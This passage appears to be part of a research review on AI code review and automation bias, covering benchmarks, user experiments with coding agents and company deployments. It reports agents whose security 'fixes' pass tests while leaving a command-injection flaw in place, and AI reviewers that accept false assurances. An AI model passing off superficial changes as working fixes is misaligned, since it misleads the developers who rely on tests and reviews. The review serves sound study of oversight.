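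Other evidence puts the share of bad comments higher. Developers rejected 56% of the CodeRabbit comments that Lin and colleagues studied. They rejected 36% of the comments about functional defects as invalid, compared with 25% of those about maintainability. Invalid comments include redundant and out-of-scope remarks as well as false claims. So the tool's move towards functional defects came with more false alarms. However, the sample excludes the more than 90% of CodeRabbit's comments that received no reply. Developers may have applied some of those suggestions without replying, so the true rejection rate could be much lower.

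Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, often judged correct code to be faulty. The models made this mistake more often when the prompt asked for an explanation and a corrected version as well as a verdict, as many review tools do. The models in that study could not run the code. In a newer study, Shen, Zhang and Wang tested models that could run it, and 216 of the 232 rejections included a concrete input or a command with its result.

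For tools that comment on whole pull requests, the best results are still low. In *OpenCodeReview*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) compared AI reviewers on 200 pull requests with 1,505 expert-verified comments, using F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Their own tool scored 25.1% with Opus 4.6, while the same model scored 11.6% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. A score of 25.1% means that precision or recall, or both, was no higher than that. A correct finding that is missing from the experts' list counts as a false alarm, so these scores understate precision by an unknown amount.

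### The calculation behind 82.1%

CRBugBench also estimates what people and agents could catch together. People alone catch 50% of the bugs, the best agent catches 71.9%, and their combined findings cover 82.1%. The researchers describe this as an opportunity for collaboration, but the combined figure comes from separate reviews, not from people working with an agent.

The 50% comes from the design. The researchers used 500 bugs that people had caught before the merge and 500 that people had missed, so people "catch" exactly half. The agent found 64.2% of the ones people missed. The combined share is therefore

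0.5 + 0.5 × 0.642 = 0.821.

This assumes that people with the agent's findings in front of them would still catch every bug they caught without it. Automation bias is precisely the possibility that they would not. The agent missed 20.4% of the bugs that people had caught, which is 10.2% of the whole set. If people kept all the agent's correct findings but rediscovered only a share *s* of those bugs, the total would be

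71.9% + 10.2% × *s*.

The researchers assume that *s* is 1, which gives a total of 82.1%. The total would be 77.0% if people still found half of these bugs, and 71.9% if they searched for nothing themselves. The person's own search therefore adds at most about ten percentage points here. Even a reviewer who had stopped searching would appear to have improved from 50% to 71.9%.

The same numbers give some evidence on whether people and AI reviewers find the same bugs, which the experiment with 29 developers left open. People had caught 55% of the bugs that Opus 5 found and 36% of those it missed, an odds ratio of about 2.2, where 1 would mean that their findings were unrelated. If GPT-4's findings and the developers' had overlapped to the same degree, developers who searched as hard as before should have found about 66% of the injected issues with GPT-4's review. They found 50%, which supports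 the idea that the review narrowed their search, although 66% is just inside that experiment's uncertainty interval and the code and models were very different.

None of these percentages describes review in general. The equal split reflects how many bugs the researchers sampled from each source, and the sample excludes bugs that nobody noticed. The same problem affects a comparison between human reviewers and Sashiko, an AI reviewer for the Linux kernel. According to its project description, Sashiko is "in some sense" already above the human level because human reviewers had missed every bug in its test set. People therefore score zero on that test by definition, and any tool that finds a single bug beats them. The description also gives an estimate of well under 20% for false positives, based on limited manual checks, and classes most of them as a grey area.

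### Are people worse at finding severe bugs?

CRBugBench also compared the kinds of bug that people and agents find. It reports that people were relatively better at finding maintainability issues (odds ratio 2.7) and relatively worse at finding severe bugs (odds ratio 0.45). It therefore suggests dividing the work, with people looking after the long-term health of the code and agents looking for subtle but critical bugs.

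The comparison has a serious weakness, because bugs entered the two halves of the benchmark in different ways. A bug caught before the merge needed only a reviewer's comment and a correction by the author, which is little enough effort to be worthwhile even for a small problem. A bug found after the merge needed somebody to notice it, write a reasonably detailed report and fix it, which people are much more likely to do for a crash than for a minor annoyance. The post-merge half will therefore contain a larger share of severe bugs than the full set of bugs that reviewers missed.

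Suppose a project has 200 severe and 200 minor bugs, and reviewers catch half of each. Users later report 80 of the 100 remaining severe bugs but only 40 of the 100 remaining minor ones. A benchmark built from the caught and reported bugs would contain 180 severe bugs, of which reviewers caught 56%, and 140 minor bugs, of which they caught 71%. The odds of reviewers catching a severe bug would appear to be half those of catching a minor one, even though they caught both kinds at the same rate.

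Selection could exaggerate people's advantage in maintainability in the same way. Users seldom see code that is merely hard to change, so they don't report it, and the data contains few of the maintainability issues that reviewers missed. The finding that agents do better on severe bugs than on mild ones is more reliable, because the researchers ran the agents on both halves and adjusted for which half each bug came from. Showing that people are worse than agents at finding severe bugs would require a test in which both review the same code and all of its bugs are known.

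### When AI reviewers rely too much on other sources

AI reviewers can also accept claims that they could have checked. In one CRBugBench task, from the browser-testing tool Selenium, a condition didn't do what a code comment and the pull request's description said it was supposed to do. Every model approved the condition because it relied on those two statements. In a task from the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and checked other parts of the file against it.

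Memory may mislead a model in a similar way. Given only the problem report, Opus 5.5 reproduced 67% of the lines in Django's official fixes that were not in the report, so it had probably seen many of those fixes in training. When it drew on memory of the official fix in a review, it accepted 71% of the wrong changes, compared with 46% in other reviews. Shen, Zhang and Wang suggest that the model may accept a change because the change resembles the fix it remembers, but they caution that the changes in those reviews may also have been harder to review.

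Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, directly tested AI models' reliance on another program. The models had to decide whether functions written in C or C++ contained a security flaw, and were given notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. The study covered eleven model configurations and 916 pairs of functions, each with a vulnerable version and a repaired one. Some notes falsely said that a vulnerable function contained a safety check (a false assurance), and others falsely said that a repaired function lacked one (a false alarm). The models could have refuted either kind by reading the function.

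The AI reviewers mostly checked the alarms but accepted the assurances. One model, deepseek-chat, disputed at least 80% of the false alarms but only about 28% of the false assurances. It identified 75% of the vulnerable functions when it had true notes about the relevant operations, and 64% when it had false assurances about the same operations. False alarms raised the share of repaired functions it correctly cleared from 67% to 79%, apparently because it looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

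The model could recognise most false assurances when Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim in a separate step, refuting 76% of them and 79% of the false alarms. The same asymmetry appeared on average across seven further models, and false assurances significantly reduced detection in four of them, by 13 to 19 points. One of the seven was affected by neither kind of false note. Most of the models ran without extended reasoning, and they saw each function in isolation, so the size of the effect may differ for an agent that explores a repository and runs tests.

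Liu and Gao connect this result to automation bias in people. In code review, the kind of error matters because a false alarm leaves a comment that somebody can examine, while a false assurance can lead the AI reviewer to leave no comment. A person who relies on the AI then has no sign that anything needs checking, so an error in the analyser could get past both the AI and the person.

Telling the models to be careful did not reliably help. Presenting each assurance as a claim to verify raised detection from 64% to 82% on the first set of functions, but on new functions it rose only from 38% to 45%, which could have been chance. Checking the notes in a separate step worked better. On 300 new pairs, Liu and Gao had deepseek-chat check the notes first, then showed it which claims the code contradicted. Its detection rose from 54% to 66% when the assurances were false, with no loss when the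 notes were true. A second model gained only six points, which was not statistically significant.

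## Programmers checking an agent's code when the tests pass

The AI models that Liu and Gao tested mostly accepted false notes saying that code was safe. Programmers face a similar temptation to accept an agent's code when it passes automated tests. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people check such code. Nearly all participants did some checking beyond the tests, but they still missed most of the bugs the tests had let through.

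### An agent that was sometimes wrong

Thirty-six people aged 19 to 35 each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. Six participants rated themselves as beginners in Python, 23 as intermediate and seven as advanced. Each task had a written brief describing one function, which the participant asked the agent to write. The agent edited the file directly. Participants could then read and change the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent.

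Before moving on, participants had to pass automated checks whose contents they could not see. The researchers told them at the start that these checks covered only basic functionality and that passing them did not guarantee the code met every requirement.

The researchers also controlled what the agent wrote. In two of the six tasks, its code was correct. In two others, it contained a silent defect, which broke one of the requirements but passed the checks. In the last two, it contained a blatant defect, such as returning nothing at all, so the checks failed and a comment described the problem. Each participant did two rounds, with one task of each kind per round, in an order that varied from person to person. After the first round, they saw how their three solutions had done.

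The programmers resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable outcome (39%). They resolved 10 of 36 in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. A defect counted as resolved only if it was gone from the final code, so noticing it was not enough.

Beginners in Python resolved 17% of their silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. The groups were small, but the trend was statistically significant. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so people who often delegated work to agents had apparently not learned to catch the agents' mistakes.

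### Where the checking broke down

In the billing task, the function had to calculate what each member of a club owed. It was supposed to add approved charges to the total, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's code ignored refunds too. If a member paid 50 dollars and got 50 back, the total should have been zero, but the code gave 50.

Rerunning the example in the brief would not necessarily reveal this, and neither would testing a cancelled charge, which the code handled correctly. Participants had to think of testing a refund or spot the mistake by reading the code. They then had to realise that the result was wrong, fix the code and confirm the fix. Nine of the 12 people who encountered this defect resolved it, the best result for any task.

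Dissanayake and colleagues used participants' messages, test inputs and edits to work out how far each person got in checking the code. The 43 misses divide as follows.

| How far the participant got | Silent defects missed |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a generic way | 23 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
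| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

The most common failure was generic checking, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. One participant ran the tests and the required checks and reported that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". The brief also required the code to ignore capitalization. Another participant noticed that the supplied example did not test this, tested it, and found the defect.

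Only six of the misses therefore came from people who stopped when the checks passed. The warning that the checks were basic may have helped keep that number low, but every participant received it, so no comparison can confirm this. Most of the others who missed something kept checking but did not ask what the existing checks had left out.

These counts are approximate. Two researchers who independently coded the same sample of participants' messages and test inputs agreed 75% of the time. The method also relies on visible actions, so it can miss a participant who read the code closely and reasoned about it without typing anything.

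In the second round, people checked about as often as before, but their checks were better. They produced evidence of the defect in 20 of 35 tasks, up from 15 of 36, and recognised what it meant in 19 of those 20, up from 11 of 15. Practice and suspicion may each explain some of this. One participant said that failing a task in the first round made them think there might be "a trap in the questions". Few people who work with an agent are told so promptly and reliably which bugs they have just missed.

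Success rates also varied widely by defect, from 8% to 75%, so the overall 39% depends heavily on which six defects the researchers chose. In the hardest task, the function had to merge overlapping classes in a gym's timetable, but the agent's code also merged back-to-back classes, such as one ending at 10:00 and another starting then. Only one of 12 participants resolved this. The faulty line used "<=" instead of "<", and it may have looked familiar because many standard routines for merging intervals join those that touch.

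### Confidence, thoroughness and time

Participants were usually confident in the faulty code they handed over. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had resolved the defect than when they had missed it (4.3 versus 4.1 in the first round, and 4.2 versus 3.9 in the second). On the timetable task, which all but one of them got wrong, average confidence was 4.1.

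Confidence was just as uninformative in the experiment with 29 developers, and a third experiment had a similar result. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) gave short functions with assertions written by a language model to 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. An assertion is a line of code that tests whether a result has the properties it should. Participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether or not the assertion was correct, and whether or not they had judged it correctly. Unlike Dissanayake and colleagues, the researchers found no evidence that experience or skill in Python improved people's judgement.

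*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) reports that when researchers who write scientific software evaluated AI-written code, their confidence in their evaluation was not reliably related to the checks they reported. It was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in their ability to do the task alone.

Dissanayake and colleagues also asked participants how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions, and the answers were more useful. The average rating was 4.1 for resolved defects and 3.5 for missed ones. Among the 16 people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other, the gap was 0.9 points. The ratings were informative mainly when compared with the same person's other ratings, because some people give higher scores than others. It is also unclear whether checking more thoroughly helped people find bugs or finding a bug made them feel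 they had been thorough.

The same problem affects the result for time. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the bug and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The 10.8 minutes include fixing the bug and testing the fix, so the difference may not mean that longer checking finds more bugs. Kaufman's experiment is more informative because nobody had to repair anything. People took an average of 123 seconds to reject an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds to accept one, so recognising an error seems to take longer than overlooking it.

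The time someone spends on a piece of code is still a poor guide to whether it is safe. Participants spent an average of 8.7 minutes on the timetable task, which they nearly always got wrong, and 6.1 minutes on the billing task, which they usually got right. People who resolved a defect spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% for those who didn't, which would fit with reading and thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably differ between successes and misses.

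### After a visible failure

Overall, the results don't show that a failed check made participants more careful with the next task, even though it gave them a reason to distrust the agent. Participants resolved 39% of silent defects that came before the blatant one in the same round and 40% of those that came after it. This comparison is imperfect because everyone had already encountered a blatant defect in the first round before starting the second.

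Timing seemed to matter, however. When the silent defect came immediately after the blatant one, participants resolved 12 of 24. When a task with correct code came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure briefly makes people more alert and that a single success is enough to undo this. That would fit with what people told them in earlier interviews. One described checking an AI's work at first and then stopping "once I know it is doing a good job".

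The evidence for this is very weak. The 11 tasks came from only six people, and one more success in those tasks would have made the difference statistically insignificant on a standard test. All 11 were the last task in their round, when people may have been tired, but only half of the 24 were. The published totals also do not quite match. The 40% figure corresponds to 14 defects resolved after a blatant one, but the breakdown by timing adds up to 13. The researchers call the result suggestive. An experiment to test it would need many more people and would have to vary the number of correct tasks between the failure and the silent defect.

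### How much a passing test is worth

Outside the laboratory, some experienced developers rely on passing tests in much the same way. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents, 12 of them at one large technology company. Participants often treated passing tests as a guarantee that the agent's code was correct. One said that test results were easier to review than the code. Another argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, they could treat the code as "a complete black box". Interviews cannot measure how many bugs these habits let through.

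Programmers have some reason to rely on tests, because code that passes them is usually right. *SWE-ABS* (2026) measured how often passing code is wrong on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. Leading agents had produced 11,041 changes that passed the original tests, and the researchers' stricter tests rejected 2,184 (20%) of them. Some of the rejected changes may have been valid, since a test can require details that the problem never specified. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that the new tests for 53 of the 500 problems were tied to particular behaviour of the official solution, and that the SWE-ABS researchers revised or removed those tests before counting the 2,184 rejections.

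In Dissanayake's experiment, by contrast, half of the code that initially passed the checks was wrong. If people caught 39% of the defects when only 20% of passing code was faulty, about 12% of the code they accepted, whether unchanged or corrected, would still be wrong. They might catch fewer than 39%, though, because someone who seldom finds a defect has less reason to keep looking. They might also catch more, because they would have to live with the consequences of missing one. One participant in the experiment said the tasks felt low-stakes and did not seem to deserve much effort.

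Reviewing the tests instead of the code only helps if people can judge the tests, and Kaufman's results give reason to doubt that they can. Most of the errors in that experiment would have caused false alarms, because an assertion counted as incorrect if it failed on some correct results. Assertions that are correct but incomplete give false assurance, because they let faulty code pass. Participants' ratings of completeness were only weakly related to the number of bugs an assertion could detect (a correlation of 0.18, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Adding a plain-English explanation did not help them judge whether assertions were correct.

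Professional reviewers say they are more sceptical of tests when an AI wrote the code. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 41% of practitioners said tests covering the risky behaviour most often convinced them to approve a human's pull request, but only 24% said so of an AI's. For AI-authored pull requests, 55% relied mainly on their own reasoning through the critical cases, the kind of checking that worked in the billing task, compared with 28% for human ones. Yet in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people, only a quarter said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it, and all but one had accepted code that was later found to have a subtle bug.

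There is also direct evidence that experts do not simply defer to passing tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, nearly all of which had passed the benchmark's tests. METR told them about the pass but not who had written the code. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing pull requests, even after an adjustment for how strict they were with human code. Some objections concerned code quality, but others were that the change did not solve the problem or broke other code.

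This does not show how many bugs the maintainers missed, because nobody knew the full set of bugs in advance. They also rejected about a third of the human-written changes that the projects had merged, so some of their apparent vigilance may be strictness. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, maintainers who know a project well, and whose only job is to judge the change, do not accept it just because the tests pass.

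### An agent's code and a colleague's

Unlike someone reviewing a colleague's pull request, Dissanayake's participants had requested the code themselves and had its requirements in front of them, which should make a missed requirement easier to notice. But they also had to finish the task, and no reviewer would read the code after them.

The colleague is also a source of information. In Rahman's survey, 78% of practitioners said that an author's track record influenced their initial trust in a human's pull request, and 73% mentioned the author's familiarity with that part of the code. For an AI's pull request, only 44% gave weight to the familiarity of the person who prompted it. A reviewer can also ask a colleague why they wrote a line a certain way. Participants could ask the agent, but an agent that has misunderstood a requirement may repeat the misunderstanding in its answer.

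The aid was also different. Instead of an AI reviewer's comments, participants saw a passing check, which applied to the whole program and marked no particular lines. The experiment therefore cannot show whether comments draw attention away from unmarked code, which was the main concern in the experiment with 29 developers. The results here are more relevant to an AI reviewer that approves a change without comment, or to the automated tests that run on most pull requests before a person opens them.

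The experiment does not establish that passing checks caused participants to miss defects, because no group reviewed the silently defective code without seeing it pass. Many participants would probably have missed the timetable defect anyway, because it was hard to find. The blatant defects don't provide this comparison, because the failed checks came with a description of the problem.

### Security fixes that pass the tests

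Tests are especially likely to miss security flaws because they usually use ordinary inputs rather than the ones an attacker would try. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that built a system command from text supplied by a user, which would let an attacker add their own commands. An agent limited the text's length and renamed some variables but still passed the text to the system. The available tests passed because they used only harmless text. The researchers confirmed 170 such silent failures in 1,030 runs of seven agent systems. All the systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so that rate is weak evidence about current agents.

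Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful or Harmful?*, have designed an experiment to test whether people let such flaws through more often when an AI helps them. Unlike Dissanayake's, it includes a condition without AI. Each participant repairs four vulnerable Python programs, two with a language model and two without. The participants are split into two groups, and each group uses the model on the two programs that the other repairs without it. Nobody tells participants what the vulnerability is or where it is.

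Participants can run a visible set of tests as often as they like. When a participant submits a final version, the researchers also run hidden "Ghost Tests", which check for other ways to exploit the same flaw. A repair that passes the visible functional tests but fails any of the security tests counts as a "fake fix". Biolo and colleagues expect people to work faster with the model but to produce more fake fixes.

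So far they have published the plan and a pilot with eight PhD students, who used GPT-4o-mini and had 20 minutes per program.

| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 16 | 16 |
| Mean time (minutes) | 15.6 | 13.8 |
| Ran out of time | 5 | 7 |
| Passed the functional tests | 9 (56%) | 8 (50%) |
| Passed all security tests | 7 (44%) | 8 (50%) |
| Fake fixes | 2 | 0 |

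The students were slightly faster with the model on average, although more of them ran out of time. The result for fake fixes was the opposite of what the researchers had predicted, but the sample is far too small to settle the question, since a count of zero in 16 submissions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 20%. The students reported trusting the model's output with little verification because they knew little about the databases and vulnerabilities involved. They also noticed that changing a single line could sometimes make the visible tests pass.

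The researchers plan to recruit 60 freelance developers for the main study and give them 30 minutes per program. The newest models they plan to use, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, are already well behind the best available. Since a stronger model could again hide a drop in people's own checking, the researchers would also have to record which of the model's proposed repairs were fake and how often the developers caught them.

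## AI review in companies

Company studies look at AI reviewers used on real code by programmers who have deadlines and will have to maintain the result. They show whether people like the tools and act on their comments. But few count the bugs that both the tool and the person miss, so they provide little evidence on whether people search less for bugs when they have an AI reviewer.

### Reviews upfront or on request at WirelessCar

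*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) compared two prototypes at WirelessCar, a Swedish software company. The first, for AI-first review, gave reviewers a summary of the change and a list of possible problems before they began. The second only answered reviewers' questions. The researchers designed the second prototype partly in response to the experiment with 29 developers, hoping that people would read all of the code if no AI comments steered them.

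Both prototypes used OpenAI's o4-mini model and could search the code change, the rest of the repository and the ticket describing the required feature. Ten developers each reviewed two of the company's pull requests, one with each prototype. Four belonged to the team that owned the code, and six came from other teams.

Most developers preferred the upfront review, especially for large pull requests and unfamiliar code. Some said they would rather ask the AI questions as needed when they knew the code well or wanted to keep control of the review. One developer would "let AI do most of the work" on a small change that carried no risk, while some preferred to lead the review themselves when the change was critical.

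Relying on the AI for low-risk changes is reasonable, because a missed issue there does little harm. Relying on it for unfamiliar code is riskier, because a reviewer who doesn't know the code is less able to notice what the AI has left out. One participant worried that by focusing on the AI's suggestions, "maybe I could miss something else." Another thought that a team that now misses ten issues might miss only two with AI. The researchers did not count defects, so their study cannot show whether either was right.

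The developers may also have wanted the summary more than the list of problems. The upfront prototype supplied both, while the researchers encouraged people using the other prototype to ask specific questions instead of requesting a summary, so anyone who mainly wanted to know what the change was about had a reason to prefer the upfront version. One participant suggested that the AI summarize the code first, and that the reviewer then look for issues before asking the AI whether there were any more.

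Another participant expected the tool to help most with colleagues who usually skim a change and approve it. Those reviewers already do little checking themselves, so they have little to lose by relying on the tool, and even a mediocre AI reviewer could improve their results.

### How often authors act on AI comments

*Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) examined 4,335 pull requests from three projects at the home-appliance maker Beko. Developers opened 1,568 of them after the company introduced an AI reviewer based on GPT-4. The company later required pull request authors to label each comment. They labelled 73.8% of 1,408 AI comments "Resolved", meaning they had implemented the suggestion, and 21.3% "Won't fix", meaning the suggestion was wrong or impossible to implement.

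The labels may overstate how often developers changed the code. Cihan and colleagues acknowledge that some developers may have marked comments "Resolved" without implementing them. They counted 157 commits after review comments, compared with more than 1,000 resolved comments. This difference does not prove that developers mislabelled comments, because one commit can address several.

In a survey of 22 developers, 14 thought the tool had slightly improved code quality. Respondents complained about suggestions outside the scope of the task, false reports of mistakes, and redundant new reviews after each fix. They also rated how many of the issues the AI raised they could have found themselves, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). Ten chose 3 and six chose 2, which suggests that developers would have found only some of these issues themselves, although these are their own untested estimates.

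On average, pull requests took 42% longer to close after the tool was introduced, but results varied widely among the three projects. Cihan and colleagues suggest that developers needed the extra time to deal with the AI's comments.

| | Project 1 | Project 2 | Project 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time to close, before the tool | 2 h 48 min | 6 h 6 min | 20 h 22 min | 5 h 52 min |
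| Mean time to close, with the tool | 4 h 38 min | 3 h 7 min | 30 h 51 min | 8 h 20 min |
| Human comments per pull request, before | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Human comments per pull request, with the tool | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.28 |

In Project 2, the time to close fell by half and human comments fell by almost four-fifths. Automation bias would produce this pattern if reviewers approved changes once the AI had commented. One developer in the survey feared that reviewers would think that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it". But code authors may instead have fixed problems before a person looked, leaving reviewers less to comment on. The study had no comparison group, so unrelated changes in the team's work could also explain the pattern. The tool does not always reduce human comments, which doubled in Project 1.

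Developers were less enthusiastic in a smaller trial at Ericsson. Ramesh, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson*, asked nine experienced developers to use an AI reviewer in their daily work for 15 days. Four said that it saved them time, but only two used it regularly. Four said that unsatisfactory reviews sometimes just explained the code, three that they focused on irrelevant areas, and two that they were factually wrong. The tool used small Llama models that were well behind the best available at the time, so these complaints may not apply to current tools.

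On GitHub, code authors acted on a far smaller share of AI comments than at Beko. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) followed 4,486 comments by four AI tools and 1,166 comments by people in the same 51 repositories. They counted a comment as acted on only if it made a specific suggestion and later changes to the same file carried out at least part of it. Language models made these judgements and agreed with human judgements on about 90% of a sample. By this measure, code authors acted on 0.9% to 19.2% of the AI comments, depending on the tool, and 60% of the human ones.

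The gap between Beko and GitHub does not necessarily mean that Beko had a better tool. Cihan and colleagues relied on code authors' labels, while Sun and colleagues looked for changes in the code. Beko's developers also had to respond to each comment, whereas many GitHub authors could ignore a tool that ran automatically. For the most widely used of the four tools, authors acted on 12.8% of specific suggestions when someone had to trigger the review and 6.8% when it ran automatically.

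Contributors with the least experience of a project acted on 16% of the AI's specific suggestions, compared with 3% for the most experienced. Experienced contributors may be better at recognising bad advice, or newcomers may make more mistakes for the AI to find. Newcomers may also accept suggestions they should reject. The share of suggestions that people act on is not enough to tell which of these explanations apply.

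### What acceptance rates leave out

An acceptance rate is the percentage of an AI's comments that authors act on, so it doesn't account for defects that the AI missed. Suppose that 100 pull requests contain 20 serious defects. One tool writes 100 comments about naming and documentation, and authors act on 80. Another tool also writes 100 comments, 15 of which identify serious defects, and authors act on those 15 and 25 others. The first tool has an acceptance rate of 80% and the second has a rate of 40%, even though only the second led authors to fix any serious defects.

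Over-reliance also raises the acceptance rate. A team that accepted every comment without reading it would reach 100%. A high rate can therefore mean that the tool is good, that it makes only safe and trivial comments, or that people have stopped judging its comments.

To learn about missed defects, a company has to start from the harm they cause. It can count defects found after the merge, changes it has to revert (undo), and production incidents (failures in the live service). All three measures are imperfect because some defects stay hidden for years, teams revert changes for reasons other than bugs, and good testing or monitoring can prevent an incident even when the review was poor.

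The counts also need to be adjusted for the number of pull requests. At the software-monitoring company Honeycomb, incidents rose from about 18.5 per quarter in 2024 to 32 in the first quarter of 2026 and 53 in the second. The company was also handling about 2.5 times as many pull requests, so incidents per pull request were about 30% below their 2024 level in the first quarter and 15% above it in the second. With so few incidents, some of that change may be due to chance.

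Whether the incident rate rises or falls can depend on whether it is measured per code change or per feature. According to LeadDev's *Meta tried to shrink engineering teams around AI* (2026), small AI-supported teams at Meta made 220% more code changes and shipped 36% more features, while incidents rose by 40%. Incidents per code change fell by more than half, but incidents per feature rose slightly. If AI leads people to split the same work into more changes, or to make less important changes, incidents per change will fall even if the software is no more reliable.

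Selection can also mislead, because an automated reviewer may handle safer changes than human reviewers do. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that can approve code changes without a human reviewer. It combines fixed rules, a model that predicts how risky each change is, and an AI reviewer. RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The changes it reviewed had one-third the revert rate and one-fiftieth the incident rate of other changes.

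RADAR accepts only changes that already look safe, so those figures do not show that it reviews code better than people. In the paper's example, the risk model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The remaining 90% would cause incidents at about one-thirteenth the rate of the flagged changes, even if both groups had the same kind of review. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is not a causal estimate.

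A company could avoid this problem by running its AI reviewer on every pull request but hiding the comments on a randomly chosen half. If teams normally revert 1% of changes and the AI's comments reduce that to 0.8%, the company would need about 35,000 pull requests in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Meta could collect that many within weeks, but Beko's three projects produced only 1,568 pull requests with the tool.

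Fewer reverts would still not show that people kept searching for defects, since a good enough tool could reduce reverts by itself. The same experiment could test this directly, because the AI would also have reviewed the pull requests on which its comments were hidden. The company could compare how often people caught the defects that the AI missed, with and without its other comments in view. If people caught them less often when they could see the comments, the AI would have made them search less.

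Most companies do not seem to track the defects that reach production. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports on a November 2026 survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by the trade publication LeadDev. Only 22% said that their organisations tracked these defects, while 30% said that theirs tracked how much AI they used. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, sponsored the survey.

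In the same survey, 74% said that a person always or usually verified what the AI reviewer flagged. This checking protects against commission errors but not omission errors.

### More code for the same reviewers

Reviewers may also search less because they have more to read. At Meta, significant lines per human-merged change rose by 105.9% in a year, and changes per developer rose by 51%. Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the increase in changes to AI agents. If both averages apply to the same changes, each developer produced about three times as much code as a year earlier. Reviewers with the same total time would then have about a third as much time per line.

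Adams and colleagues report that the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours is falling, and that some large groups have thousands of changes waiting for review. This backlog shows that reviewers cannot keep up, but it doesn't measure how carefully they read the changes they do review.

The LeadDev survey comes closer to measuring that, although it relies on self-reports. Two-thirds of respondents said that pull requests had grown, and 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. While 82% said that developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code, 58% said that they understood the intent of such code but not every detail. Another 11% mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. The sponsor benefits if companies believe that people cannot keep up, so these figures need support from other sources. DX found that the median pull request had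 grown by 64%, but it also has a commercial interest, since it sells tools for measuring developer productivity.

Management targets can add to the pressure. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. Such a target counts merged pull requests even if reviewers missed defects in them, and careful reviews that delay merging make it harder to reach.

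Economic research also suggests that human work limits the gains from AI, though it does not single out review. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that large gains in writing code shrank before they reached releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, meaning that one is a poor replacement for the other. In a standard economic model with that elasticity and equal weights, doubling AI's contribution while holding human effort constant raises output by only about 21%.

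The Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton studied 100,000 engineers at 500 companies. According to a summary by the engineering-analytics company Jellyfish, they found faster coding and no apparent harm to code quality, but no significant increase in features shipped. Jellyfish adds that pull requests are moving faster in its own data. In the LeadDev survey, by contrast, 38% of respondents said that reviews had slowed and 25% that they had sped up. Faster approval would not show that reviewers are coping, because a pull request also closes sooner if the reviewer only skims it.

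Review workload does not always grow as fast as code output. Trellis (2026) reports that the code its team shipped each month grew almost three times faster than the human review workload. Pull requests became longer, but reviewers asked almost everyone for fewer changes per pull request. The code may have improved before it reached reviewers, or reviewers may have looked less closely at longer pull requests. Data on defects found later would help distinguish these explanations.

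Workload makes automation bias harder to detect in companies, many of which adopted coding agents and AI reviewers around the same time. If reviewers then miss more defects, they may be relying on the AI's comments, or they may have too much code to read. Parasuraman and Manzey's review of complacency suggests that the two causes can reinforce each other.

### Why practitioners disagree

Programmers who write publicly about AI review disagree about whether it improves the code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to help analyse 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, then proposes a theory of how AI affects review, made up of 67 causal relationships. According to the theory, a heavier workload makes reviews shallower, and polished AI-written code makes reviewers less careful, while scepticism about AI makes them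 read more closely.

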